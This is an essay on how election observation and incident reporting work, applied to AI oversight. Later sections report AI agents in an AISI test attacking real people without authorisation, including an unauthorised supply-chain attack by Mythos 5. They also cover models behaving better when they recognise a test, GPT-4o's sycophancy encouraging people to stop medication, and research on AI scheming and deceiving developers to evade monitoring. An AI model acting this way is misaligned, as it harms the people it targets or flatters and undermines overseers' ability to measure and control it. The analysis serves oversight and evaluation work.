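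Kocharian officially won 49.48% in the first round, just short of the 50% he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers had visited about 42% of the polling stations, so if they lowered his share by 5.9 points at each one, they lowered it by about 2.5 points nationally. Hyde concludes that observers may have caused the runoff.

The lists did not cover the country evenly. Observers went to 70% of the stations in the capital but only 28% in one rural region. When Hyde allowed for differences between town and country and for Kocharian's popularity near Nagorno-Karabakh, where he came from, the gap was still 5.5 points.

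A field experiment in Moscow found a larger effect and used more careful randomisation. Enikolopov and colleagues worked with the Russian group Citizen Observer during the parliamentary election of December 2011. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), they randomly selected 156 of the city's 3,164 ordinary polling stations and kept the choice secret, even from the observers, until the last possible moment. United Russia's vote share was 10.8 percentage points lower where they sent observers. The party's official share in the city was 46.6%.

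The observers reported serious violations at 43 stations and could not get a copy of the official count at another 38. At many stations, officials threw them out before the end for supposedly breaking the rules. The researchers therefore regard 10.8 points as the minimum amount of fraud, since some must have gone ahead despite the observers.

The Moscow result may have been unusual. *Election observer effects* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities during the same election. The observers had little effect on turnout or the ruling party's vote. An observer group in another city could not safely have assumed that its presence would change the ruling party's vote by 10 points.

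### An effect without fraud

A change in the vote doesn't prove that observers stopped anyone from cheating. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* makes this objection to the Armenian result, and Hyde's own work in Indonesia shows that it deserves attention.

Before the runoff of Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, Hyde helped the Carter Center randomly select the villages and neighbourhoods that its observers would visit. Few people expected fraud. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, received about 6.5% more votes in the places on the observers' lists than in the others, while her opponent's votes hardly differed between the two groups.

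Hyde compared the villages on the observers' lists with those not on them. Observers reached only 23% of the listed villages, probably the easiest to find, so comparing visited with unvisited villages would have brought back the bias that the random draw had removed. Observers also visited nearly 2% of the unlisted villages, so being listed raised a village's chance of a visit by about 21 percentage points. Dividing the 6.5% difference between the two groups by 0.21 gives an effect of about 31% for each village visited, close to Hyde's estimate of 32%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, however, from about 6% to 57%.

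Hyde suggests that some polling stations closed early, before everyone had voted. Observers often said they might come back for the closing, so officials kept the stations open, giving Megawati's less enthusiastic supporters time to vote. Megawati did tend to do better in villages with higher turnout. But Hyde proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and no one has tested it separately.

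### When fraud moves next door

Suppose two equal groups of polling stations would each have 10 cases of fraud without observers. Observers go to the first group, and some of the cheats move to the second.

| | Cases without observers | Cases with observers in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Watched stations | 10 | 6 |
| Unwatched stations | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 20 | 19 |

The observers reduced the total by only one case, because three of the four cases that disappeared from the watched stations moved to unwatched stations nearby. Counting cases only at the watched stations would suggest a reduction of four, and comparing the two groups after the election would suggest seven. Assigning the observers at random would not have prevented these errors, because the unwatched stations no longer show what would have happened without observers.

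Comparing watched and unwatched stations can also understate the effect of observers. If their presence makes officials everywhere more careful, fraud might fall to 6 cases at the watched stations and 8 at the others. The difference would then be only 2 cases, even though observers had prevented 6.

In Armenia, the 5.9-point gap could in principle have come entirely from displacement. If Kocharian had lost 3.4 points at the observed stations and gained 2.5 at the others, his national total would hardly have changed, because there were more unobserved stations. Officials didn't know the observers' routes in advance, which makes a complete shift unlikely, but the figures alone can't rule it out.

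Displacement would have had much less effect on the Moscow estimate of total fraud. Observers covered only one station in 20, so any votes they displaced would have been spread over the other 19. If all the fraud at the observed stations had moved, it would have raised United Russia's share at the others by only about half a point, although the observers would then have measured the fraud without reducing it.

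Researchers can separate the two effects by randomizing twice, first choosing which districts will have any observers and then which stations within those districts will have them. Stations in districts without observers show what would have happened if no one had been observing, provided that fraud doesn't move across district boundaries.

### Voter registration in Ghana

Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, used this design when Ghana registered voters in 2008. The authorities had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million. Some people had lost their cards and registered again by mistake. But the parties were also driving supporters to registration centres, and each accused the other of registering people illegally.

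The researchers worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), a network of Ghanaian groups. They grouped similar constituencies in threes and randomly chose one from each group to receive observers, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas (subdivisions of a constituency). Observers made unannounced visits to these areas over the 13 days of registration.

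The number of registered voters had grown by an average of 26% since 2004. The table gives the estimated differences from areas in constituencies without observers.

| Type of area | Growth in registration |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, with one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, with no observed area within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
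| Unobserved, with one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

The last two rows show the displacement. An observer within 5 km raised registration in an unobserved area by 2.7 points, possibly because party agents took some of their supporters to the next centre. The effect was stronger over shorter distances, which fits this explanation. Yet even these unobserved areas had slightly less growth than areas in constituencies without observers. The observers seem to have made agents more cautious across the constituency, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the displacement.

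A simpler analysis that ignored neighbouring areas found no clear effect of observers. Observed areas were often close to one another, so some of the registrations displaced from one observed area went to another, which masked part of the reduction. Displacement can therefore hide the effect of observers as well as exaggerate it.

Registration might also have slowed because officials became stricter when someone was watching. When the researchers asked officials two months later, about 60% of those in areas observers had visited said staff had asked people for identification, compared with 56% elsewhere. Many of these officials had not worked during the registration, so their answers are weak evidence. But stricter officials in one area would not explain why registration rose in the next area.

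Counting both effects, Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. This supports placing observers closer together where agents can easily drive to another centre. It also supports sending them well before election day, because a name added to the register in August can be used to cast a false vote in December.

### Fraud and intimidation in Ghana

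Four years later, CODEO took part in another experiment, which Hanson describes in *Brief 11*. Researchers randomly chose whether observers would cover 30%, 50% or 80% of the sampled polling stations in a constituency, and then chose the stations. They assigned observers to 1,292 of 2,310 stations in 60 constituencies. They looked for signs of fraud, which were more ballots than voters at a station or more voters than names on the register. These figures were available for stations with and without observers.

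Hanson reports that fraud was about 60% less likely at observed stations. Parties moved some of it to unobserved stations, especially in their strongholds, where their agents had better contacts. In closely contested constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers.

The parties could also switch from fraud to intimidation. Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016) report in *Online Appendix* the share of polling stations in closely contested constituencies that had intimidation during voting.

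| Share of stations with observers | Intimidation at observed stations | Intimidation at unobserved stations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 4% | 30% |
| 80% | 4% | 10% |

In contested constituencies where observers covered half the stations, intimidation was rare at the stations they watched and common at the others. Across the constituency as a whole, it was 10 or 11 points higher than the researchers' baseline. Turnout, which ballot stuffing inflates, was about nine points lower, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. In strongholds, overall intimidation fell and turnout showed no clear change. An observer group that measured only fraud in the contested areas might have thought it had succeeded, even though more voters were being threatened at nearby stations.

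These detailed figures call for caution. The 30% group had only five contested constituencies and the other groups had nine each, so one violent constituency could greatly change a group's result. If parties simply moved intimidation away from observers, it is also hard to explain why unobserved stations had so much less of it when coverage rose to 80%.

Every constituency in the experiment had observers, so the researchers used unobserved stations in the 30% group as the baseline for what would have happened without observers. If parties had already moved fraud or violence to those stations, the baseline was too high and the observers' net benefit looks larger than it was.

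### Telling officials that someone will check

An observer can affect an official's choices without being in the room. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015), Callen and Long describe an experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. They randomly chose 238 of 471 polling centres and gave the managers a letter saying that researchers would photograph the results sheets and compare them with the official figures. Theft of election materials fell by about 60%, and candidates with political connections received about 25% fewer votes.

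Callen, Gibson and colleagues tried a similar letter in Uganda in 2011. Officials who received it were more likely to post their results outside, as the law required. Their results sheets also contained fewer runs of neighbouring digits, such as 3 followed by 4, which people tend to overuse when they invent numbers. The effect on the president's vote share was less certain, because it appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

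Sending a polling official a letter warning that someone will photograph the results sheet costs less than stationing an observer, and one person can photograph sheets at several stations. But the official has to believe that someone will come, and the sheet must be available to compare with the reported results. The warning also does little to prevent ballot stuffing, which the sheet doesn't reveal.

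Polling stations that receive a letter announcing a check are no longer a good sample of the country. If their officials behave well because of the letter, observers can learn little from their results about stations that received none. A group that wants both to deter misconduct and to estimate how common it is can announce that it is watching but keep the sampled stations secret. It can also send letters only to stations outside the sample.

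Governments that want to cheat may adapt to a check after they have seen how it works. Sjoberg's *Autocratic Adaptation* (2014) studied Azerbaijan, where the government had installed webcams in some polling stations. Reported turnout was lower at the stations with cameras, which suggests less ballot stuffing. But there were signs that officials had switched to falsifying the count, which is harder to see on a webcam, so the government could take credit for openness and still get the result it wanted.

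### What publication might do to a provider

An AI provider is in some ways like the Afghan officials who received a letter announcing the monitoring. If a volunteer group announces that it will test a chatbot's advice on drug doses and publish the results, the company has a reason to correct the advice before the test, because its customers and regulators may read the report. Nobody appears to have tested this experimentally on AI providers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

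Displacement would work differently with AI systems, however. A party that needs 10,000 false votes must find them elsewhere if observers stop it at one polling station. An AI provider has no need for its model to recommend dangerous doses, so correcting one answer doesn't send the bad advice to somebody else. Because everyone uses the same model, a real correction can also protect millions of people who have never heard of the volunteers.

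The more likely problem is that engineers will fix too little. They may correct the answers about the 50 drugs on the volunteers' list and neglect other drugs, or correct the answers in English but not in Tamil. A provider may also have a commercial reason to keep some kinds of harmful behaviour. If flattery makes people use a chatbot more, the provider may remove the most embarrassing examples and keep the milder ones.

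Volunteers could measure this by copying the Ghanaian method. They would write questions about 100 drugs, ask them all, then publish a random half of the list with the date of the next test and keep the other half secret. Suppose 10% of the answers in each half are dangerous at first. If that figure later falls to 2% for the published drugs but only to 9% for the secret ones, the provider's fixes were mostly limited to the published drugs. If it falls to 4% for both, the improvement is general.

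A general improvement in the drug answers still wouldn't prove that publicity caused it, since a routine update might have improved every answer. The volunteers could compare the drug answers with answers on another medical subject that they had tested secretly and never mentioned. Publicity about drugs should affect those answers less, whereas a better model would probably improve both sets.

### When a model takes a situation for a test

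A dishonest election official who hears that observers caught someone in the next village may be more careful the following day. But a chatbot normally can't see other people's conversations and has no career to protect, so publishing a bad transcript changes its behaviour only if the provider then changes the system or trains a new version.

A model can behave differently when something in the conversation suggests a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found that models could tell test scenarios from real use when asked. That alone does not show that they draw the distinction without being asked, or that it affects what they do.

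An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI agent believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute as uncertain how far an agent involved had believed it was in a fictional test.

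A model that thinks the people it is targeting are fictional may treat them worse than it would treat real people. A test would then overstate the danger, whereas observers usually worry about tests understating it.

On 23 October AISI published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). Researchers could test whether such a model's beliefs affect its behaviour by replaying the scenario and telling it that its target is a real person who has nothing to do with the test. If it attacked just as often, that would be evidence against the idea that it attacks only because it thinks nobody can be hurt, although it might treat the warning as part of the test.

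A good result can be just as hard to interpret. If a newer model attacked less often in the same scenario, it might be safer, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the scenario as a test. If models get better at recognising tests, a good score in an artificial test will be weaker evidence that they behave well in use.

The effect on an estimate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *p* be the rate of a harmful behaviour in real use and *r* the share of test conversations that the model treats as tests. If it always behaves well in those and normally in the others, then

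measured rate = *p* × (1 − *r*)

If the behaviour occurs in 2% of real conversations, but the model recognises 60% of the tests and avoids the behaviour in those, volunteers will measure a rate of 0.8%. In 1,000 tests they will find about 8 cases instead of 20. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.8%.

### Do volunteers look like testers?

Volunteers may have an advantage over professional testers here. Laboratories often write artificial scenarios and run them in large batches. Someone who asks a chatbot about her father's heart pills because he has just taken two by mistake has a real question, so her conversation contains no artificial clues that suggest a test. If she later gives the conversation to a monitoring group, the group can see how the system behaved in real use.

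This advantage largely disappears when organisers give volunteers a script. Suppose 500 volunteers open new accounts and paste in the same question about the same drug, with no earlier conversation and no follow-up. Their prompts may look more like a test than a laboratory's best scenarios do. The provider could also notice the repeated question and treat those accounts differently, much as a dishonest election official might treat sampled polling stations differently if the list leaked.

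Volunteers have more natural conversations when they use their own words, but without a script like NDI's, nobody can tell whether two chatbots differ or whether two volunteers asked different things.

Organisers could measure how much this matters by randomly giving half the volunteers the script and asking the other half to get the same information in their own words, during their normal use of the chatbot. With 1,000 conversations in each group and harmful answers in 0.8% of one and 2% of the other, the difference would be 1.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.0, which is just enough to detect. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more conversations.

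A gap of this kind would mean that the organisers' scripted tests gave too low a figure for ordinary use, but it would not prove that the model had recognised the script. People who write in their own words leave out details, make spelling mistakes and mention their worries, and any of these can change an answer.

Volunteers may also change their own behaviour once they know somebody will read their conversations. They may stop asking about embarrassing symptoms, or try to provoke the chatbot into saying something worth reporting. Conversations from before they joined would avoid this problem, as long as the volunteers didn't choose which ones to hand over.

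## Open calls for reports in elections

Many election groups now invite people to phone a hotline and display the reports on a public map. Callers have usually seen a problem and decide alone whether it is worth reporting, whereas an observer at a sampled polling station fills in the whole form even if nothing goes wrong.

The Russian observer group Golos launched its Map of Violations in 2011 with the news site Gazeta.ru. Anyone, including voters, observers and polling officials, could fill in a web form or phone a hotline, according to Russian Election Monitor's *‘Extremists’, ‘foreign agents’, and the abuse of administrative resource* (2021). Each report had a place and a category, such as ballot stuffing or pressure from an employer, and a moderator read it before it appeared on the map. Golos called the entries "possible violations" because moderators could reject spam but couldn't tell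 whether a ballot box in another city contained extra ballots.

Golos built its own software, but the idea came from the Kenyan platform Ushahidi. Ushahidi's successor for Kenyan votes, Uchaguzi (Swahili for "election"), started with the 2010 referendum, according to Knight Foundation's *Uchaguzi* (2012). While people were still voting in the 2013 election, HumanIPO counted 770 reports on the map. Of these, 173 were about positive events, and most of those said everything was fine. In August 2017 Uchaguzi received more than 7,000 reports, according to CIO Africa. Text messages made up 63%, and 24% came from websites, including newspaper articles, so some reports repeated what journalists had already found.

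None of these totals shows how many reports were true. The Colombian observer group MOE grades the reports on its website by the evidence they contain, and only 13% had hard evidence such as a video. The other 87% may still have been true, since few people film an official offering them money.

### Four numbers multiplied together

The number of true reports depends on four things:

reports = uses × rate of harm × share noticed × share sent in

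"Uses" are the occasions on which something could go wrong, which might be counted as voters in an election and as conversations or tasks in a database of AI incidents. Reports could double because wrongdoing doubled, because turnout doubled, because a news story taught people what to look for, or because a radio station read out the hotline number.

Suppose a well-connected city sends in 1,000 reports and a remote district with the same number of voters sends in 100. At least three situations could explain the district's 100 reports.

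| Place | Voters | Affected by a problem | Noticed it | Sent a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1,000 |
| District with a tenth of the city's problems | 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| District with the same rate of problems | 100,000 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 100 |
| District with twice the rate | 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 100 |

The map looks the same in all three cases. False reports and repeated reports of the same event would add to the totals, while overwhelmed moderators would reduce them.

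Russia's regional elections of 2022 had a much larger gap. Golos (2022) published 1,824 reports, of which 754 came from Moscow and none from Karachay-Cherkessia, a republic in the Caucasus. Moscow has far more voters, but also a strong community of observers, and Golos warned that its counts partly reflected how active observers were. Karachay-Cherkessia was probably not free of fraud. During the 2018 presidential election, volunteers watching polling-station webcams reported ballot stuffing at three stations there, according to Golos' *Preliminary statements on results of public monitoring of the presidential elections* (2018).

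The types of report also depend on who sends them. The largest category on the voting days in 2022, with 321 reports, was violations of the rights of observers, election officials and journalists. Observers know at once when officials throw them out of a polling station, and they know where to complain, but voters may never find out that someone used their name to cast a second ballot.

People's expectations affect what they notice, too. Daxecker, Di Salvatore and Ruggeri compared incidents of fraud in Nigeria's 2007 elections with what Nigerians believed had happened. These beliefs depended partly on people's attitudes, information and community networks, so they were not simply a record of local fraud.

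### Fewer reports from a worse election

The map received about 2,000 reports on the single voting day of Russia's 2018 presidential election. In 2024 voting lasted three days, and Golos received just over 260 reports on the first day, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Express review of the first voting day on 15 March* (2024). Even if the other two days had each brought as many, the total would have been less than half the 2018 figure.

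But the 2024 results looked more suspicious. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that unusually many polling stations gave round figures for turnout and for the winner's share that year. The large group of stations with middling figures, seen in earlier elections, had disappeared. Meduza cautions that such anomalies alone don't prove fraud, but says they usually reflect it.

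Reports on the map about home voting, in which officials take a ballot box to people's houses, fell from 160 in 2022 to 35 in 2023. Golos (2023) blamed legal restrictions on observers, which left fewer people able to report. Different regions voted in those two years, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but observers can't easily report on home voting if they aren't able to follow the ballot box.

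Golos closed in July 2025, after a court imprisoned its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants. Global Voices' *Russia has lost its 'Voice'* (2025) predicted that activists would have to work harder to stay anonymous. At the parliamentary election of September 2026, another map listed about 217 cases of coercion and administrative abuse, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026). The number of reports had fallen, even though Meduza considers this election the least fair of the Putin era.

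### More reports and less cheating in Colombia

An experiment in Colombia found more reports of election irregularities and apparently less wrongdoing where adverts encouraged reporting. *All Eyes on Them* (Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro, 2022) describes the experiment, which covered 698 small and medium-sized municipalities during the mayoral elections of October 2019. In 473 of them, chosen at random, Facebook users saw adverts about reporting irregularities, starting three days before the vote. Some adverts gave a link to MOE's website, some urged people to report without saying where, and some combined the link with the appeal. In the other 225, the adverts only reminded people of the election date.

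The researchers could not use the reports to measure wrongdoing, because the adverts were meant to increase reporting. They searched local and national news for irregularities instead, leaving out stories that came from MOE's reports. They also examined the second digits of the vote counts. In many natural sets of numbers, low second digits are slightly more common than high ones, and a different pattern can be a sign of manipulation.

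| Average result | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to MOE per municipality | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Reports that MOE rated medium or high for trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Irregularities in the news per municipality | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Municipalities with suspicious digits | 52% | 43% |

Reports rose by 67% while irregularities in the news fell by 41%. If the news is a fair guide to the change in wrongdoing, reports per irregularity nearly tripled. Careless or invented reports probably don't explain the rise, because better-supported reports increased even more, by 94%. Someone who had only MOE's reports would have concluded that the campaign increased irregularities.

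The link seems to have mattered more than the appeal. Adverts with the link clearly increased the number of reports, whether or not they also urged people to act. The increase from the appeal alone was small and could have been due to chance. Many Colombians were apparently willing to report a problem but didn't know where to do it.

The campaign also reduced the vote for candidates whom local people expected to cheat. Before the adverts appeared, the researchers asked 6,121 residents which candidates were likely to break the rules. Candidates with above-average ratings for cheating lost about 2.5 percentage points of the vote where the campaign ran. The ratings had some basis, since they had a correlation of about 0.4 with an independent group's background checks on candidates in 48 municipalities.

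In 312 of the municipalities with adverts, every candidate for mayor had received a letter about the campaign two months earlier. Irregularities fell slightly more there, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of municipalities that sent at least one report rose by about 5 percentage points where candidates had received letters and by 22 where they had not. Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro suggest that the warned candidates behaved better and so gave people less to report.

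The evidence on wrongdoing has gaps. Most of the fall in the news measure was in vote buying, and a candidate who expects reports may buy votes more discreetly, which journalists would miss. The digit test doesn't depend on journalists, but it is better at detecting false registration and false counts than at detecting bribes. Researchers also disagree about how much an odd pattern of digits proves, although this matters less here because the experiment compares similar groups of municipalities.

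Other experiments had less encouraging results. Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro cite a 2008 campaign in Georgia that taught people how to file complaints. Complaints increased, but turnout fell by about 5 percentage points, perhaps because people thought someone was watching them and might retaliate. In Mozambique in 2009, text messages inviting people to use a hotline had no clear effect on election problems.

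### Reports that officials could use in Nigeria

Catie Bailard and Steven Livingston studied nearly 30,000 public reports from Nigeria's 2011 elections that the Reclaim Naija project had collected and mapped. According to iRevolutions' *Proof* (2014), places with more reports had higher turnout in the presidential election, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between them.

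Bailard and Livingston argue that election officials learned from the map which polling stations had problems and sent resources to those stations before the presidential vote, so more people could cast a ballot there. They don't think the map made people more eager to vote. They also checked whether officials might have learned of the problems from the Nigerian media, and found no evidence for this.

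This study is weaker evidence than the Colombian one because nobody assigned the reports at random. Places with more active citizens may have both more reports and higher turnout, and statistical controls can't fully rule out that explanation. The higher turnout particularly helped the incumbent, and both better-run polling stations and ballot stuffing could have had that effect.

Whatever happened to turnout, the officials needed the names of the stations that had run out of ballot papers, not an estimate of how common shortages were in Nigeria.

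### Raising an alarm without estimating a rate

Observers have therefore settled on using incident reports to raise alarms and guide follow-up, but never to estimate a national rate.

Suppose a group has observers at 1,500 randomly chosen polling stations, and those at 30 stations report violence. Its hotline also receives 200 calls about violence. The group can estimate that violence occurred at 2% of stations, because it knows that observers at the other 1,470 saw none. It can publish the calls it has confirmed as individual cases, but it cannot add the 200 calls to the 30 observer reports to get 230 violent stations, because some callers may be describing the same events and nobody knows how many stations the callers could have reported on.

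Dividing the calls by all the stations in the country is just as misleading. In September 2026, after Russian parties had complained that officials were keeping observers out, Vedomosti's *Эксперт* (2026) reported an expert's statement that this affected only 0.3% of stations. If the figure is based on complaints, it is a minimum, because parties don't complain about stations to which they sent nobody.

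Golos used its map more carefully in 2018. Before voting day it had 549 reports about efforts to increase turnout, of which 221 involved coercion to vote. Some people said their employers or universities had told them to transfer to a particular polling station. Because of these reports, Golos checked the official figures for transfers and found that 5% of stations had received 30% of all transferred voters, about 1.66 million people. Some of these stations had been named in the reports, and many were near student dormitories or large enterprises. The official figures didn't show how many people had transferred under pressure.

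A group with observers at a sample of polling stations can go further and ask them all about a reported problem. A Georgian group did this in 2012, when it phoned its whole sample about overcrowding and had a percentage the same day.

Open reporting is also faster than sampling. On the morning of the 2018 election, an observer in the Russian town of Petushki found 46 ballots in a box before the polling station had opened, and complained. Officials cancelled the ballots and dismissed the head of the station. A report published the next day would have been too late to stop the fraud.

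A hotline can also take reports for months before the vote and from places where no observer is stationed, and callers aren't limited to the questions on a form. In 2023 the largest category on the Golos map on election day was "other", with 158 reports.

These benefits depend on having people to process the reports. According to the World Justice Project, 91 volunteers processed messages for Uchaguzi in 2022. For the 2020 American election, more than 60 students at Berkeley searched social media for signs of intimidation and violence and collected over 900 items. Citizen Evidence Lab's *5 Key Takeaways from Live Monitoring the 2020 US Election* describes how the students picked out the most serious events and wrote a short timeline of each, with screenshots, so that researchers at Amnesty International could follow them up without reading every item.

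People also need to hear what happened to the reports they send. Uchaguzi's organisers advertised it on radio and television, but a case study published by Civic Tech Africa found their plans for passing information back to the public less clear. Someone who reports a missing ballot box and never gets an answer may not report the next problem, which would then be missing from the map.

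## What public reports of AI incidents can and cannot show

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Like the Golos map in Russia, these collections depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. For the many reports that come from the news, a journalist also has to find the problem interesting.

### Three public collections

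Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also look for cases themselves. Its incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). The database added 148 incidents between May and July, and Atherton (2026) sorts these in *AI Incident Roundup* into groups such as scams, fake sexual images and chatbot conversations about self-harm.

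At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed fake videos about an election there and then worked backwards through the local news. Kosovo's count is high mainly because an editor searched so diligently, so ranking countries by their entries would overstate its problem with AI. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

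The entries also differ greatly in scale. A robotaxi that caught fire after driving over a firework counts as one incident, and so does the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 people by the chat service Discord. Some entries are added late. One case, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt, is dated March 2025 but was added to the database more than a year later.

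The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had about 18,700 entries in early November 2026, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Its data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then labels each event as an incident if harm occurred, or as a hazard if it plausibly could occur.

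Part of the difference comes from generous labelling. The software classed an experiment in which an AI agent guided an injection into a mouse's brain as an incident, although nobody had reported any harm. It classed Poland's purchase of military drones as a hazard. But OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* shows that the monitor entered nearly 700 cases of misbehaving AI, all from a study by British researchers, as a single incident. The software also labelled news articles about the study inconsistently, marking most as describing an incident and one as describing only a hazard.

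A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which requires a sudden event that becomes public. Read strictly, that definition excludes a chatbot slowly drawing a lonely user away from friends, and any harm that stays private.

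### What companies must report by law

Legal definitions of an AI incident are mostly narrower. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems have 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

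California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train the most powerful models. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which the law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
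- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

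The table applies three of these definitions to the kinds of harm that a volunteer might come across.

| Event | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, but a pharmacist stops the patient from taking it | Yes, as a near harm | No, because nobody was hurt | No |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes | Only if the harm counts as serious | No |
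| A chatbot encourages a delusion and the user dies | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot contributed to the death | Probably not |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Only if harm was close | No | Yes, if it clearly raised the risk of catastrophe |

Most of what volunteers could find in everyday use would therefore never reach the Californian authorities, even if every company obeyed the law. Airlines and other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses because they reveal a danger before anyone dies. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting such reports about AI.

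California Legislature's *CA SB53* also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. There appears to be no public count of these reports yet. The office's first annual summary is due in 2027, and according to the text published by Counsel Stack, it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Members of the public will also find it hard to use the channel as intended, because a user can notice that an agent has deleted files but can hardly know that a model has deceived its developer.

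The developer may not know about an incident either, and California's 15-day reporting period begins only when it finds out. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Some harmful systems have no provider monitoring them, because people can download open models and run them on their own computers, where no company keeps the logs. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this result to argue that the public needs incident reporting independent of the large developers.

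### How users exposed GPT-4o

The best-known success of public reporting came through social media posts, without a database or a law. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot became extremely sycophantic. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how some users complained that the new version was annoying and promised more than it delivered. Others posted conversations in which it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the Earth was flat. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it.

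OpenAI's checks before release had not prevented this, and the company admitted afterwards that it had no test specifically for sycophancy. Users found the fault because hundreds of millions of them asked their own questions, including many that no tester had thought of.

Examples of the fault were also unusually easy to share. It affected nearly everyone, so anyone who doubted a screenshot could try the same thing in ChatGPT within a minute. Many examples were funny, and users competed to invent absurd ideas for the chatbot to praise. Likes and reposts then pushed the complaints to the top of people's feeds. Dai and colleagues think this worked as a crude way of adding up reports, because it showed OpenAI that many people had the same problem. The fault was also simple to fix, since the company could go back to the previous version.

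A related problem at about the same time got much less response. People on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the April update, so it could not have caused them. National magazines covered the cases, but mostly as personal tragedies. Each case had taken weeks to develop, so nobody could reproduce it in a minute, and OpenAI had no earlier version that would obviously fix the problem.

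A less noticeable fault might never come to light through public reports. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of one heart drug when people ask in Tamil, and 300 people a week get this answer. Most of them believe it. One becomes ill, and the family blames the heart condition. Even if somebody posts a screenshot, it may not spread, because it isn't funny and few people who see it could tell that the dose is wrong. GPT-4o's sycophancy scored high on every term in the reporting formula for elections, but almost nobody would notice or report the wrong dose.

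### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Researchers can also look for complaints that never went viral, as in the study that the OECD's monitor entered as a single incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, which covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

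The first step was a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

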